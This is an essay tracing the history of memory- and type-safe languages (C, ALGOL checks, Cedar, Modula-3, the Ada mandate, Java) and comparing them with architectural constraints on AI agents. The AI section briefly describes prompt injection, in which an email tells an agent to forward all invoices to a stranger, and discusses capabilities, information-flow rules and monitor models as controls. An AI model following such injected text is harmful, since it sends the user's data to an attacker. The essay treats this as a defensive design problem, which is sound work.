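# What the history of safe programming languages teaches about enforcing constraints on AI

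## What a language can guarantee, and what an architectural constraint on AI is

A programming language is a notation for giving instructions to a computer, with rules about what the instructions mean and which combinations of them count as a program. Some languages have rules strict enough to prevent whole classes of mistake in any program that obeys them. The two best-known guarantees of this kind are memory safety, which limits the parts of the computer's memory a program can touch, and type safety, which limits the kinds of value an operation will accept. Languages with such guarantees have existed for about sixty years, but for most of that time programmers wrote a great deal of important software in languages that lacked them.

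Since about 2024, a similar idea has become more common in artificial intelligence. Developers mostly shape an AI model's behaviour by training, which makes some actions likely and others unlikely. The idea is to build the surrounding system so that the model cannot take certain actions, however its training turned out. To judge how similar the two efforts are, one has to know what safe languages guarantee and what that guarantee depends on.

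### Memory safety

A running program keeps its data in memory, which is in effect a long row of numbered cells. A cell's number is its address, and a value that holds an address is a pointer. A program is memory-safe if it can only read and write memory it has a right to. Each access must fall within the bounds of the intended object and happen while that object is still in use. Van Oorschot (2023), in *Memory Errors and Memory Safety*, calls an access outside the object's bounds a spatial error and one outside its lifetime a temporal error. For the big makers of operating systems and browsers, memory errors account for 65 to 70% or more of the vulnerabilities reported in recent years.

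*What is memory safety and why does it matter?*, an explainer based on a post by Alex Gaynor, uses the example of an application that stores to-do lists for many users. In an unsafe language, if a user asks for the eleventh item of a ten-item list, the program may return whatever is next in memory, perhaps the first item of someone else's list. If a user deletes a list and then asks for its first item, the program may read memory that now holds another user's data.

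There is less agreement on how much more the term should cover. Van Oorschot grades languages on four levels. The lowest concerns bounds and lifetime errors, and the next three concern, in order, reads of variables that never received a value, memory leaks, and data races (two parts of a program using the same cell at once, at least one of them writing). *AutoSOUP* (2026), a paper on proving memory safety automatically, uses the narrow sense of allocation, bounds and lifetime. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (2017) instead describes what a programmer can take for granted when the property holds. Every piece of code has a footprint, the memory it can reach starting from the variables it mentions, and it can neither affect nor be affected by anything outside that footprint. This version is more useful for a comparison with AI because it limits what a piece of code can do even when nobody has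 inspected the code.

### Writing to the fifth place of four

An array is a row of values of one type that sit side by side in memory. Programmers usually count its positions from zero, so a four-element array has positions 0 to 3, and position 4 is a fifth place that does not exist. In the language C a programmer can write to it anyway:

```c
int a[4];
int limit = 10;
a[4] = 99;
```

C finds position *i* by taking the address where the array begins and adding *i* times the size of one element. It does not compare *i* with the length of the array. If the compiler, the program that turns source text into machine instructions, has placed `limit` directly after the array, the assignment puts 99 into `limit`. The program continues without an error message, and some later code that relies on the old value goes wrong, possibly far from the line with the mistake. Van Oorschot describes a worse case,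 in which the stray write lands on a return address, the record of where the program should continue once the current function finishes. If the value came from an outsider, the outsider may now control what the program does next.

C does not guarantee even that an out-of-bounds write will silently overwrite memory. Such a write is undefined behaviour, which means that anything can happen, including takeover by an attacker. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the C standards committee, explains that to guarantee even a clean stop, the standard would have to require a record of every array's valid range and a range check at every access. It does not, because C's priorities are speed and ease of implementation.

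The compiler may also assume that the error never happens, and so remove a check that the programmer wrote. In one of Svoboda's examples, a program assigns to position *x* of an array and then tests whether *x* was too large. Because the assignment would be undefined if *x* were out of range, the compiler can assume that *x* was in range and delete the test, provided the code that depends on the test does nothing observable, such as printing.

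In Java the same assignment has one outcome. Oracle's *Arrays*, the Java specification's chapter on arrays, requires the running program to check every array access and raise an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` if the index is below zero or beyond the last position. The assignment therefore can't silently change other data, and `limit` stays 10. Unless the programmer has written code to handle the error, the program stops, which is serious for a payment server or a pacemaker.

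Rust, a language for the low-level work usually done in C, can catch the mistake even earlier. Here the length and the index both appear in the source code, so the compiler can compare them and reject the program. The expected message in one of Rust's own compiler tests reads "this operation will panic at runtime" (a panic is Rust's controlled stop), followed by the length and the offending index. The compiler can do this only when the index is a constant. In all other cases, according to *Array and array index expressions*, a page of Rust's reference manual, the index is checked while the program runs. One example on that page stores 10 in a variable and uses the variable to index a two-element array, which the manual marks as causing a panic.

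Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, is stricter. Its compiler accepts an ordinary array lookup only with a proof that the index is in bounds. *Arrays and Indexing*, in Functional Programming in Lean, also uses a four-element array, and a request for position 8 fails with an error that the compiler could not prove the index valid. Position 4 would fail too, because the index must be less than the array's length, which is 4. The programmer can then supply a proof, or explicitly request a lookup that is checked at run time or one that may return nothing.

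All three languages protect `limit`, but they detect the error at different times. A check before the program runs happens once, adds no run time, and alerts the developer to the error during development. But it can't use the program's inputs. If a user types in the index, the compiler can't determine its value in advance, so the language must reject the program, require the programmer to prove that the index is in bounds, or leave the check until the program runs. A check during the run can use the actual value, but it adds a little run time to every access. Most safe languages use both kinds of check.

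### Type safety and soundness

A type marks a kind of value (a whole number, a piece of text, a list) and determines which operations make sense for it. Type safety means that a program never applies an operation to a value of a type for which that operation is undefined. C lacks type safety too, because it lets a program store a value as one type and read the same memory back as another, so a number can end up being used as an address. In the second part of the article, on Java and Rust, van Oorschot observes that type-safe languages are typically also memory-safe, because they aim to eliminate all undefined behaviour.

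*A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (Milner, 1978) is the classic account of what a type checker can guarantee, and the source of the slogan that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The guarantee is narrower than it sounds. Milner defined a very small language, assigned a mathematical value to every expression in it, and added a special value, "wrong", to represent a failure detected at run time. Only two errors produce "wrong". Either a conditional has a condition that is neither true nor false, or the program tries to apply something that is not a function as if it were one.

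In slightly simplified notation, E[e]η is the value of an expression e when η supplies the values of its variables. Milner's theorem is that if the typing rules give e the type τ, and the values in η have the types the rules assumed, then E[e]η has type τ. Since the value "wrong" has no type, E[e]η cannot be "wrong". The proof works upwards from small expressions to large ones. For example, when a function of type σ → τ is applied to an argument of type σ, the earlier steps show that the function turns any value of type σ into one of type τ and that the argument's value has type σ, so the result has type τ. The theorem allows programs that run forever, because Milner gives every type to the value that represents a computation with no result. It also allows programs that compute the wrong thing, such as one that adds up the wrong column of a tax return.

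Milner also gave an algorithm that works out a program's types automatically, and proved that whatever the algorithm accepts is well typed. Together the two theorems make the checker sound, which means that every program it accepts has the promised property. Soundness matters a good deal in Milner's design because the compiled program carries no types at run time, so nothing is left to catch a mistake the checker missed. However, Milner proved the guarantee for a language without assignable variables. ML, the language that used the checker, had them, and Milner acknowledged that the theorem was harder to extend to them.

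A sound type checker can still reject programs that would run safely. Milner's example is a function that takes an operation and a pair of values and applies the operation to each half of the pair. Using it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words together would be harmless, but the checker rejects this because it requires both halves to have the same type. The programmer can get the same result by writing a special-purpose version. Milner said he did not know how burdensome it would be to do without such programs. A guarantee can exclude useful programs as well as add running time.

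### What the guarantee rests on

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold: the compiler, the runtime (the support software that accompanies a running program), the libraries and the hardware. It can be less safe than the language on top of it. For example, the runtimes of Java, JavaScript and Python often consist of C and C++ or depend heavily on them (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025, *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*).

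An escape hatch is a permitted way to do what the rules otherwise forbid, and using one shifts responsibility for the result from the checker to the programmer. Computer Things' *Programming Language Escape Hatches* (2025) lists examples from several languages, including C++, Ruby, SQL and Rust. Rust's example is the unsafe block, a marked section of code that allows a few otherwise forbidden operations.

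A foreign function interface (FFI) lets a program call code written in another language. The calling language's checker cannot inspect that code, so a Rust program needs unsafe Rust to call a C function.

Calling a program "memory-safe" therefore means that it makes no invalid memory accesses if the trusted base works and any code behind an escape hatch or across an interface follows the rules. Klabnik (2023), a co-author of the book *The Rust Programming Language*, distinguishes languages whose behaviour is defined by default, where undefined behaviour requires a special extension, from languages such as C that allow it anywhere in a program. On that view, an escape hatch weakens the guarantee, but the guarantee is still worth having because a reviewer knows where to start looking for errors.

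### Architectural constraints on AI

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. A model that acts through tools, by running code, editing files or sending messages, is an agent. Suppose an agent reads a person's email and files the invoices in one folder, and its developer does not want it to delete anything elsewhere. The developer could train the model until it reliably declines to. The evidence for this trained disposition is the model's behaviour in tests, which does not establish how it will behave on an input unlike any it was tested on. Alternatively, the developer could give the agent no means of accessing other folders. This is an architectural constraint, a limit enforced by the system's structure or by the software around the model, whatever the model is disposed to do. The difference is roughly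 that between relying on a careful C programmer to stay within an array's bounds and having Java check them.

An architectural constraint can itself rely on a trained disposition. Some developers put a second model in front of the tools to approve or block each action. This check is architectural because no action can bypass it, but the second model's decisions still depend on its training.

Some architectural constraints limit which actions an agent can express. The agent might have to write its plans in a small language with no instruction for deleting. Or it might need a capability, an unforgeable token without which it cannot perform a given action, such as writing to the invoice folder. Java's references are a close precedent. A Java program handles objects through references and cannot compute a memory address from them, so it cannot refer to an object that nobody passed to it. Capabilities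 extend this idea from memory cells to folders and outgoing messages.

Other constraints, called information-flow rules, limit where data may go, or what it may influence, once an agent has read it. An email might contain the sentence "forward all invoices to this address". An agent that follows it has fallen to prompt injection, in which an AI treats text in the material it reads as an instruction from its user. An information-flow rule could let a stranger's email into a summary but bar it from determining the recipient of any message. A capability alone would not help here, because an agent with legitimate permission to send mail can send it to the wrong person. Memory errors have a similar cause. CSET's *Memory Safety* names the lack of strict separation in memory between code and data as one of their two roots, and a language model likewise takes in its instructions and the material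 it reads as one stream of text.

The remaining kind of constraint is part of the model's design. A developer can build a model that keeps no memory from one task to the next, or whose output can only be one of a fixed list of answers. These constraints least resemble anything in a programming language. A type checker applies rules to the text of a program, but no comparable rules exist for the weights of a large model. The guarantee therefore has to come from the model's architecture, and it covers little of what the model learned in training.

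None of the three makes an agent competent or well-intentioned. An agent confined to the invoice folder can still misfile every invoice in it, much as a well-typed program can still calculate a tax return incorrectly.

Four patterns recurred with safe languages: programmers objected to the overhead, they relied on escape hatches, the guarantees covered only part of the software, and adoption was slow. Finding each of these somewhere in AI would prove little, since most engineering rules meet complaints and exceptions. To make the comparison testable, we can ask what caused each pattern with languages and whether that cause is present for AI.

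According to Svoboda, people objected to bounds checks in C because they added work at every array access. For an agent, the equivalent measurements are how much a check adds to the time the model already takes and how many tasks it causes to fail. Safe languages included escape hatches because programmers needed to do things the rules excluded, such as calling existing C code. The equivalent in AI would be things people want from agents that no rule-abiding agent can do. Coverage was partial because safe programs relied on unsafe runtimes and libraries, and an agent may likewise depend on outside tools that its constraints do not reach. Watson and colleagues offer two explanations for slow adoption, and one could easily apply to AI without the other. The first is the amount of old code, since rewriting a billion lines would cost about $1 trillion by one industry estimate. The second is that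 vendors pay for safety immediately, while the losses fall later and on other people. AI agents have much less old code of their own to replace, but there is less reason to expect the losses to fall differently. If one of these patterns appears in AI without its supposed cause, then the explanation of the language case was wrong, or at least incomplete.

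## 1960 to 1997: checked languages, the spread of C and the Ada mandate

When C appeared in the early 1970s, programmers had no existing C code to protect, and languages with stricter checking were already about ten years old. Old code, and losses that fall on other people, may explain why programmers stayed with unsafe languages, but not how those languages became more widely used than safer ones.

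### Garbage collection and checked arrays

Lisp programs build lists out of small memory cells that point to one another, and they discard lists all the time. In C, the programmer has to decide when a discarded cell can be reused. McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, gave that job to the system. When the program runs out of free cells, the system starts from a fixed set of base registers, follows every chain of pointers that leads out of them, and marks each cell it reaches. The program can't reach the unmarked cells, so the system returns them to the free list. This was the first garbage collector, and Goodman notes in *Origins of Garbage Collection* that McCarthy described it in just over a page. A program that never frees memory itself can't free it too early, which removes the usual cause of temporal errors.

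Checked arrays are nearly as old. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) described a compiler he had designed for Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer. It translated most of ALGOL 60 and reached customers in mid-1963. Hoare's first principle was that any program the compiler accepted should produce either a result or an error message that made sense in terms of the source text. The running program therefore checked every array subscript against its upper and lower bounds each time it was used. Memory was very scarce, and a program one word too long for the main store could not run at all. Hoare kept the checks even though his second principle was to keep the compiled code short.

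Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off in production runs to save time. They unanimously said no, because they already knew how often subscript errors occurred in production and how disastrous an undetected one could be.

This is one man's recollection, with no count of the customers, and they had used the checks for years before anyone asked them. They did object to another safeguard. In October 1963 Hoare passed on their request that ALGOL stop requiring programmers to declare each variable before using it. The ALGOL committee politely refused, saying that declarations were the best protection against coding errors. One likely reason for the difference is that a declaration means extra typing in every program, while a subscript check makes no work for the programmer until it finds a mistake. If so, whether people object to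 overhead depends partly on whether it takes up their own time or the machine's.

### What C left to the programmer

C, by contrast, grew out of the work of Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, who were writing the Unix operating system on very small computers (Ritchie, 1993, *The Development of the C Language*). Thompson's first machine had 8K words of memory. His first language for it, B, treated memory as a row of identical cells, and `V[i]` was shorthand for the cell *i* places after the start of *V*. C inherited this rule, which is why it allows the stray write to `a[4]`.

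Ritchie added types to B in 1971 because the language did not suit the team's new computer, a PDP-11. B handled single characters awkwardly on that machine, which was about to get floating-point arithmetic, and programs had to convert an index into an address every time they followed a pointer. Type safety, Ritchie writes, seemed less important then than it became later. Designers trying to remove one small conversion at each pointer were unlikely to add a bounds check in its place.

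The group also had no safer language that would have done the job. Fortran, PL/I and Algol 68 all looked far too large for a group of that size to implement. The realistic alternative to C was assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds to one machine instruction. The group did not seriously consider rewriting Unix in B, because B ran much more slowly than assembly. C was fast and compact enough, and in the summer of 1973 they rewrote the core of the system in it.

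An operating system also has to deal with raw memory. Ritchie wanted a C structure to describe the bytes that a program reads from a Unix directory, and there was no good place among those bytes to hide a pointer to an array. A hidden length would have raised the same problem. Small computers can't fully explain why C lacked bounds checks, because Hoare had kept his on machines that were also short of memory.

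C then spread with Unix. When the group tried to move its tools to other computers, it had most trouble with the other operating systems, so it moved Unix as well. Steve Johnson wrote a C compiler that was easy to adapt to new machines, and during the 1980s C reached nearly every type of computer, including personal computers. Ritchie considers the success of Unix the most important cause of C's spread, and says C's portability also helped Unix. He also credits the language's small size, which allowed small compilers, and its closeness to what real machines do.

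C programs requested memory during a run through a library routine, and the programmer had to keep track of it. Ritchie calls C "hostile to automatic garbage collection". Early compilers did not check that a function received arguments of the right type, so the programmer had to. BCPL, from which B descended, stored a count of each string's length in front of it. Thompson replaced the count with a marker at the end of the string, partly because a small count limited the string's length and partly because keeping the count seemed less convenient.

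Johnson also wrote `lint`, a separate program that read C code and reported suspicious constructions. Its use was optional, and many programs in the older, looser style survived, as did compilers that accepted them. When a committee standardised C in the 1980s, less than twenty years after the language was created, it added a way to declare the types of a function's arguments but judged that it could not outlaw the old form, because existing code used it.

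### Unsafe modules in Cedar and Modula-3

Researchers at Xerox PARC tried to combine safety and low-level access in one language. *A description of the Cedar language* (Lampson, 1983) presents Cedar as a language for everything from systems software to large applications. Cedar was based on Mesa, which let programs construct and alter pointers freely. No garbage collector can work reliably under those conditions, so the designers had to find the features that allowed this and exclude them from a safe subset.

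A Cedar programmer could mark a region of code as CHECKED, TRUSTED or UNCHECKED. CHECKED was the default and allowed only the safe subset, so code there could not cause memory corruption. In a TRUSTED region the programmer could use unsafe features but had to make sure that calling the code was safe. Checked code could call trusted code but not unchecked code. A mistake in an unchecked region could still damage data that checked code relied on, so the marks showed who was responsible for an error but did not contain its effects. According to a PARC report, *On Adding Garbage Collection and Runtime Types to a Strongly Typed Statically Checked Concurrent Language* (1984), most new Cedar code used the safe subset, while older Mesa code could keep its unsafe features.

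Modula-3, from the late 1980s, followed Cedar. Modula-3's *Safety* explains that someone has to write the code that gives a device controller its address, and that neither a compiler nor a runtime can tell whether the address is valid. If the language forbids such code, programmers will write it in another language, but if it allows such code everywhere, the safety guarantee is worthless. Modula-3 therefore allowed a few unsafe operations, but only in modules labeled UNSAFE. The manual's page on *Unsafe operations* describes one of them, LOOPHOLE, which treats the bits of one value as a value of another type.

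The manual's most important rule, on its *Safety* page, is that a safe module may not import an unsafe interface, but an unsafe module may offer a safe one. The programmer, instead of the compiler, must then guarantee that no safe caller can cause an unchecked error through that interface. Rust later applied much the same idea to single blocks of code. Neither Cedar nor Modula-3 came close to replacing C. Ritchie lists Modula-3 among the languages whose compilers produced C as an intermediate step, which put a C compiler in the trusted base of a safe language.

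### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. It got into some machines through `fingerd`, a Unix service written in C that answered queries about a machine's users. The service read each query with `gets`, a library function that copies a line of input into an array without checking that it fits. The array had room for 512 bytes, and the worm sent 536. The surplus overwrote the return address, so the machine ran the worm's instructions. A common estimate, little more than a guess, is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet.

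With bounds checks, the same input would have crashed one minor service. The worm showed that a missing check could let a stranger take over many computers, when most programmers still thought such mistakes just caused crashes.

Languages hardly changed after the worm, partly because the repair to `fingerd` was a one-line switch to a function that takes a length, which made the hole look like one programmer's slip. The worm also guessed passwords and exploited a debugging feature in a mail program, and no type checker or bounds check would have stopped either. The Defense Department's research agency responded by founding an emergency response team to react faster to the next attack. The C committee was then completing a standard whose stated aim was to codify existing practice. The standard came out at the end of 1989 with `gets` still in the library, where it remained until 2011. More than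 four years after the worm, Ritchie himself criticised C's arrays for the trouble they cause for optimising compilers and future extensions, but not for their effect on security.

### The Ada mandate

By then the Defense Department had gone further than anyone else, before or since, in requiring a safer language. Official advice on memory safety since 2022 has mostly not been binding. The department mainly wanted to save money. In 1974 it expected to spend more than $3 billion a year on software development, in over 300 languages or versions of languages, according to *Programming Language* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. A common language would let the department reuse programs and move programmers between projects. No existing language met the requirements for computers inside weapons and other equipment, so the department held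 a design competition. A team under Jean Ichbiah won it in 1979, and the department named the language Ada.

Ada was much safer than C. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) lists run-time checks in Ada 95 for array indexes and null pointers. Programmers could still free memory by hand or switch checks off, so the language was not strictly memory-safe. Hoare, who had advised the project since 1975, thought Ada was far too complicated to be reliable. In his 1980 lecture, he urged his audience not to use Ada, as it then stood, in nuclear power stations or missiles. He later praised the language in the foreword to a 1987 textbook, according to a Usenet discussion of the lecture.

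In June 1983, Under Secretary Richard DeLauer issued the first order, telling the services to use Ada for new mission-critical systems from 1984. Few Ada tools existed then, and most systems kept using other languages. In March and April 1987 the department issued two directives. Directive 3405.2 required Ada immediately for computers built into weapons. Directive 3405.1 also required it for intelligence and command systems, and for all other software unless another approved language would be more cost-effective over the software's lifetime. Projects that wanted to use another language were supposed to obtain a waiver, though commercial off-the-shelf software didn't need one.

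Congress then turned the policy into law, because its committees believed that too many systems were still being built without Ada. Section 8092 of Public Law 101-511, quoted in GAO's *Programming Language* (1991), required Ada for all Defense Department software after 1 June 1991 "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. The section does not define cost-effectiveness or set a penalty. GAO found that the services disagreed about when a project needed a waiver. Their rules ranged from requiring one for any new code outside Ada to requiring one only when such code exceeded a certain share of the total. A Usenet poster called martin, writing from an Air Force address in January 1992, mentioned further exceptions that needed no approval, such as software for a single user or with a life of less than three years.

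The waiver figures come from GAO's 1989 audit and from the briefings that the National Research Council received:

| Service | Requests, 1984–87 | Approved | Waivers granted from 1992 to the council's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Army | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Navy | 43 | 23 | 14 |

The Navy's waiver requests began in 1985 and concerned only commercially available computers. By July 1988 the Navy had refused two requests and was still considering 17. It requested no waivers for its custom-built computers because nobody had finished an Ada compiler for them.

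Thirty-one waivers in about four years is very few compared with the amount of non-Ada code. In 1994, about 79% of the department's mission-critical software was written in third-generation languages, which are ordinary high-level languages such as Fortran, C and Ada. Of that software, 33% was in Ada, 37% in other approved languages and 22% in C, which the department had never approved. Some of this code was older than the rule or exempt from it, but the council still concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process.

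The council also heard why project managers avoided requesting waivers. A request went to an assistant secretary or to the head of acquisition for the whole service, and managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them. Some used Ada where it made little economic sense, while others used another language without asking. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge, never wavered in public on the requirement, but that neither he nor any other Pentagon official cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver. The council judged that the officials who granted waivers lacked the expertise to assess as many requests as full compliance would have brought.

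### Costs, compilers and programmers

GAO could not work out what Ada cost. It traced about $201 million, up to 1988, to three organisations that promoted Ada or related methods, and about $190 million to studies, demonstrations and tools. The two sums partly overlap. GAO found no project designed to measure long-term savings, and in December 1987 the Under Secretary of the Army said he had yet to see convincing evidence of such savings.

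The early compilers were, in the council's words, "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive". They were a particular problem for real-time systems, which have to react within a fixed and often very short time. Of 100 Ada projects that GAO examined, 44 also used assembly language. GAO did not establish the reason in each case, but programmers generally used assembly for the parts that had to run fastest. Engineers at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the Defense Department, advised projects to confine the assembly code to a few modules. Cedar's designers had built similar advice into their language.

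Staffing was harder to fix. The council cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of the 1.92 million professional programmers in the United States worked in Ada. In job advertisements that the committee checked in two newspapers, Ada accounted for under 3% of the references to languages and tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23%. Only six of the 53 leading computer science programmes taught Ada. Programmers who expected to leave the defence industry one day had good reason to learn another language. Projects also wanted to use commercial databases and window systems, whose makers typically supplied a C interface first. The Ada version came months or years later and often cost more.

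As a language, Ada did well in the best comparison the council found, a 1995 study by Zeigler of one large project in compilers and tools, with over a million lines each of Ada and C. The C code had 0.68 defects per thousand lines and the Ada code had 0.10. After an adjustment for the extra lines that Ada needs, Ada had about a sixth as many defects per feature and cost about a quarter less. The programmers were unusually experienced, and the study counted defects of all kinds, so it can't show how much of the gain came from memory checks. Boeing, however, used Ada on 60% of the systems in its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

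### The end of the mandate

The National Research Council's committee recommended that the department keep the Ada requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and drop it for everything else. If the department would not spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support, the committee wanted it to drop the requirement entirely. At the time, the department was planning to cut its Ada budget from $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997. The committee also proposed replacing waivers with a process in which other engineers would review the choice of language along with the rest of a project's design. Two firms that sold Ada products had representatives on the committee, which makes its recommendation to end most of the mandate rather more persuasive and its praise of Ada slightly less so.

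Paige went further and ended the requirement for all software, including weapons, in a memorandum of 29 April 1997, *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige 1997). Projects were to choose a language based on cost, risk and the need to work with other systems. They still had to consider Ada, but no longer needed a waiver to reject it. An executive at Rational, a leading Ada company, told Keller, a reporter on military electronics, that engineers might feel less hostile to the language once it was no longer compulsory.

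Most requests for a waiver from the Ada mandate were granted, but asking for one was slow and risky for a manager's career, so ignoring the mandate was easier. The figures therefore only partly support the reading that the mandate failed because exceptions were easy to get. Stricter waivers would have made the problem worse by giving managers another reason not to ask. A rule for AI agents could run into the same problem.

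The other reading, that the commercial market had moved elsewhere, better explains where Ada was adopted. Weapon software had few commercial counterparts, and Ada became its most common language, with nearly 50 million lines in use by the mid-1990s. In payroll and logistics, where companies could buy ready-made products, the department had about 8 million lines of Ada and more of Cobol. The comparison is imperfect because the rule was also stricter for weapons, and the Navy did not apply it to information systems until 1991. But Boeing chose Ada as its preferred language for airborne software without a mandate, which suggests that the language could succeed on its merits in that kind of work.

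Enforcement could have put more Ada into the department's own systems, but it could not have made database companies write Ada interfaces or universities teach the language. The council thought that the rule had already pushed some projects into poor choices, such as going without good tools for building screens because the tools did not produce Ada. The department did control the timing. It imposed the rule in 1984, when the compilers were bad, and planned to stop paying for Ada in 1997, when they had become good and one of them was free. Many organisations outside defence had tried Ada in the mid-1980s and rejected it. By the time the tools improved, they had invested in other languages and were unwilling to reconsider it.

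## 1995 onwards: Java and TypeScript make checking ordinary in applications

The computer maker Sun Microsystems released Java, a checked language, in 1995. Programmers took it up although nobody required them to, while the Defense Department was failing to get its own contractors to use Ada. Meyerovich and Rabkin's *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (2013) found that Java was the most common language between 2000 and 2010 on SourceForge, then the main site for open-source software. About a fifth of the projects there used it.

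### How Java enforces its rules

A Java compiler produces bytecode, which is instructions for an imaginary computer. A program called the Java Virtual Machine (JVM) carries out those instructions on whatever computer the user has. Java's main attraction in 1995 was the applet, a small program that a web browser downloaded from a page and ran. The browser could not determine which compiler had produced an applet, or whether someone had written the bytecode by hand to do damage. Checking the source code therefore could not protect the user, so the JVM had to check the bytecode.

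Before a piece of code runs, Java's bytecode verifier steps through its instructions and works out what type of value each variable and temporary result would hold at each point. An instruction that adds whole numbers must be given two whole numbers, and one that reads part of an object must be given a reference to an object of the right kind. Where two paths through the code meet, the verifier keeps only the type information that is true on both. If a variable would hold a number on one path and a reference on the other, later instructions can't use that value. Bytecode that passes these checks can't turn a number into a memory address. *SafeCheck*, a paper on Java's unsafe operations, treats this verification and the ban on direct memory access as the basis of the language's safety.

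With the verifier, memory safety depends on the verifier being correct rather than the compiler. In 1996, researchers at Princeton found flaws in early versions of Java that let a hostile applet run its own machine code.

Some facts only emerge during the run, so the JVM also checks array indexes, empty references and conversions between types. One of these checks repairs a hole in the compiler's own rules. Java lets a program treat an array of strings as an array of general objects, which is convenient for a routine that has to sort anything:

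```java
String[] names = { "Ann" };
Object[] things = names;
things[0] = 42;
```

The compiler accepts all three lines, although the last one would put a number in an array of strings. The JVM records each array's element type and checks every object that a program stores in the array against it. Here the check fails, and the JVM throws an `ArrayStoreException`. Java's compile-time checker is unsound for array stores, so the JVM catches these errors at run time.

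Java also has no instruction for freeing an object. It leaves that to a garbage collector, as Lisp does.

### Why programmers chose it

Sun gave Java a syntax close to that of C++, let people download the tools free of charge, and supplied a large standard library. The same bytecode ran on Windows, Unix and the Macintosh. Few people would have let a stranger's C program run inside their browser, so safety mattered as a means to applets, which users could see. Applets faded, and browser makers dropped them in the 2010s, while Java flourished on business servers. There, companies ran code that their own staff had written or chosen, so this argument for safety was much weaker.

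Meyerovich and Rabkin provide the best test of the common claim that safety was rarely the reason for choosing a language. They combined data on more than 200,000 SourceForge projects with several surveys. The most relevant survey had 1,679 responses, mostly from people who followed links on technology sites such as Slashdot in the summer of 2012, and 92% of the respondents were professional programmers. They rated how strongly each of 14 factors had influenced the choice of language for their most recent project. The survey focused on a real project because people tend to describe an ideal language when asked what they want.

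Open-source libraries had the most influence on which language respondents chose, with over 60% rating their influence medium or strong. The next factors were existing code that the project extended, the language the group already used, and how well the programmer and the team knew the language. Performance, portability, speed of development and tools followed. Safety and correctness came tenth, and simplicity was last, at 25%. Safety mattered somewhat more in companies with over 100 employees. The SourceForge data are consistent with these answers, because a language's overall popularity and the developer's previous language were enough to predict more than three quarters of choices.

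The respondents were volunteers who liked reading about technology, and they answered 17 years after Java appeared. Safety's tenth place also doesn't necessarily mean they were indifferent to it. By 2012 Java, Python and JavaScript, all memory-safe, were among the most used languages in the sample. Someone choosing between Java and Python gets memory safety either way, so it can't affect the decision. The survey is good evidence that safety seldom decided which language programmers chose, but much weaker evidence about whether they would have given it up.

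In another of the surveys, Meyerovich and Rabkin asked 415 participants in an online programming course, most of them working programmers, to rate 22 language features. Garbage collection came ninth and static types (types that the compiler checks before the program runs) came fifteenth. Both prevent errors, but garbage collection also saves programmers from having to free memory by hand. In a smaller group of 96 professionals from the same course, 36% saw the value of static types, compared with 62% for unit tests, which run one part of a program on examples. Only 8% thought that most of the value of static types came from finding bugs. The course used Ruby, which has no static types, so its students probably leaned against them.

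One possible explanation, from Meyerovich and Rabkin's essay *Socio-PLT*, is that programmers may not be moved by a benefit they can't observe directly or immediately. A memory error that never happened is very hard to observe. Ada's advocates asked programmers to do more work now in return for reliability over the life of a system, whereas Java offered reliability along with an immediate reduction in work.

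### What the safety cost

Early JVMs interpreted bytecode, decoding each instruction again every time it ran, so Java earned a reputation for being slow. Just-in-time (JIT) compilation removed most of that slowness. A JIT compiler translates bytecode into machine code while the program runs, concentrating on the parts that run most often. Sun's HotSpot, released in 1999, made the technique standard for Java.

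The JIT compiler also removes many of the safety checks. Suppose a loop adds up the elements of an array. The index starts at zero, rises by one each time and stops at the array's length, and a Java array never changes length. Every access is therefore within bounds, and the machine code doesn't need to check. The JIT compiler has proved this, whereas a C compiler in one of Svoboda's examples deleted a bounds test by assuming that the programmer had made no mistake. Checks remain where a program accesses array elements in an unpredictable order. Pressler and Buckley describe the effect there as "a small loss of performance" in *JEP 471*, a proposal for changing Java.

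Garbage collection was harder to justify, and its effect on speed was harder to measure. Hertz (2006), in *Quantifying and Improving the Performance of Garbage Collection*, notes that people often cited its perceived slowness as a barrier to adoption. But a Java program contains no instructions to free memory, so there is no manual version to compare it with. Hertz and Berger (2005), in *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management*, made one. They ran each Java program once and recorded when it last used each object and when that object became unreachable. Then they ran the program again in a detailed processor simulator, which freed each object at one of those two times. The simulator counted the work of freeing the object as part of the program's work, but not the work of looking up the record.

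The collector's speed depended on how much memory it had. With five times as much memory as manual management used, the best collector was as fast. Hertz and Berger measured an average slowdown of 17% with three times as much memory, and nearly 70% with twice as much. A collector could be ten times slower when it needed more memory than the machine had, because data then had to move to and from disk.

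This comparison is unfair to garbage collection in one way, because the simulated programmer never frees an object too early and never forgets to free one. It favors garbage collection in another way, because the programs were written in Java, and someone writing the same software in C would probably create fewer separate objects. The collectors are also twenty years old now. But the exchange of memory for speed explains a good deal about where Java was adopted. A company could cheaply buy more memory for a payroll server, so the performance objection was weak there, and Java did best in software of that kind. The objection was sound for the core of an operating system or a small device, which had no memory to spare.

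Java's developers are still reducing the amount of memory Java programs use. Every Java object has a header, a few bytes of bookkeeping in front of its data. Java 27, released in September 2026, shrinks the header from 96 bits to 64 by default. According to HappyCoders' *Java 27 Features (with Examples)*, this cuts the memory objects use by roughly 10 to 20%.

### Native calls and `sun.misc.Unsafe`

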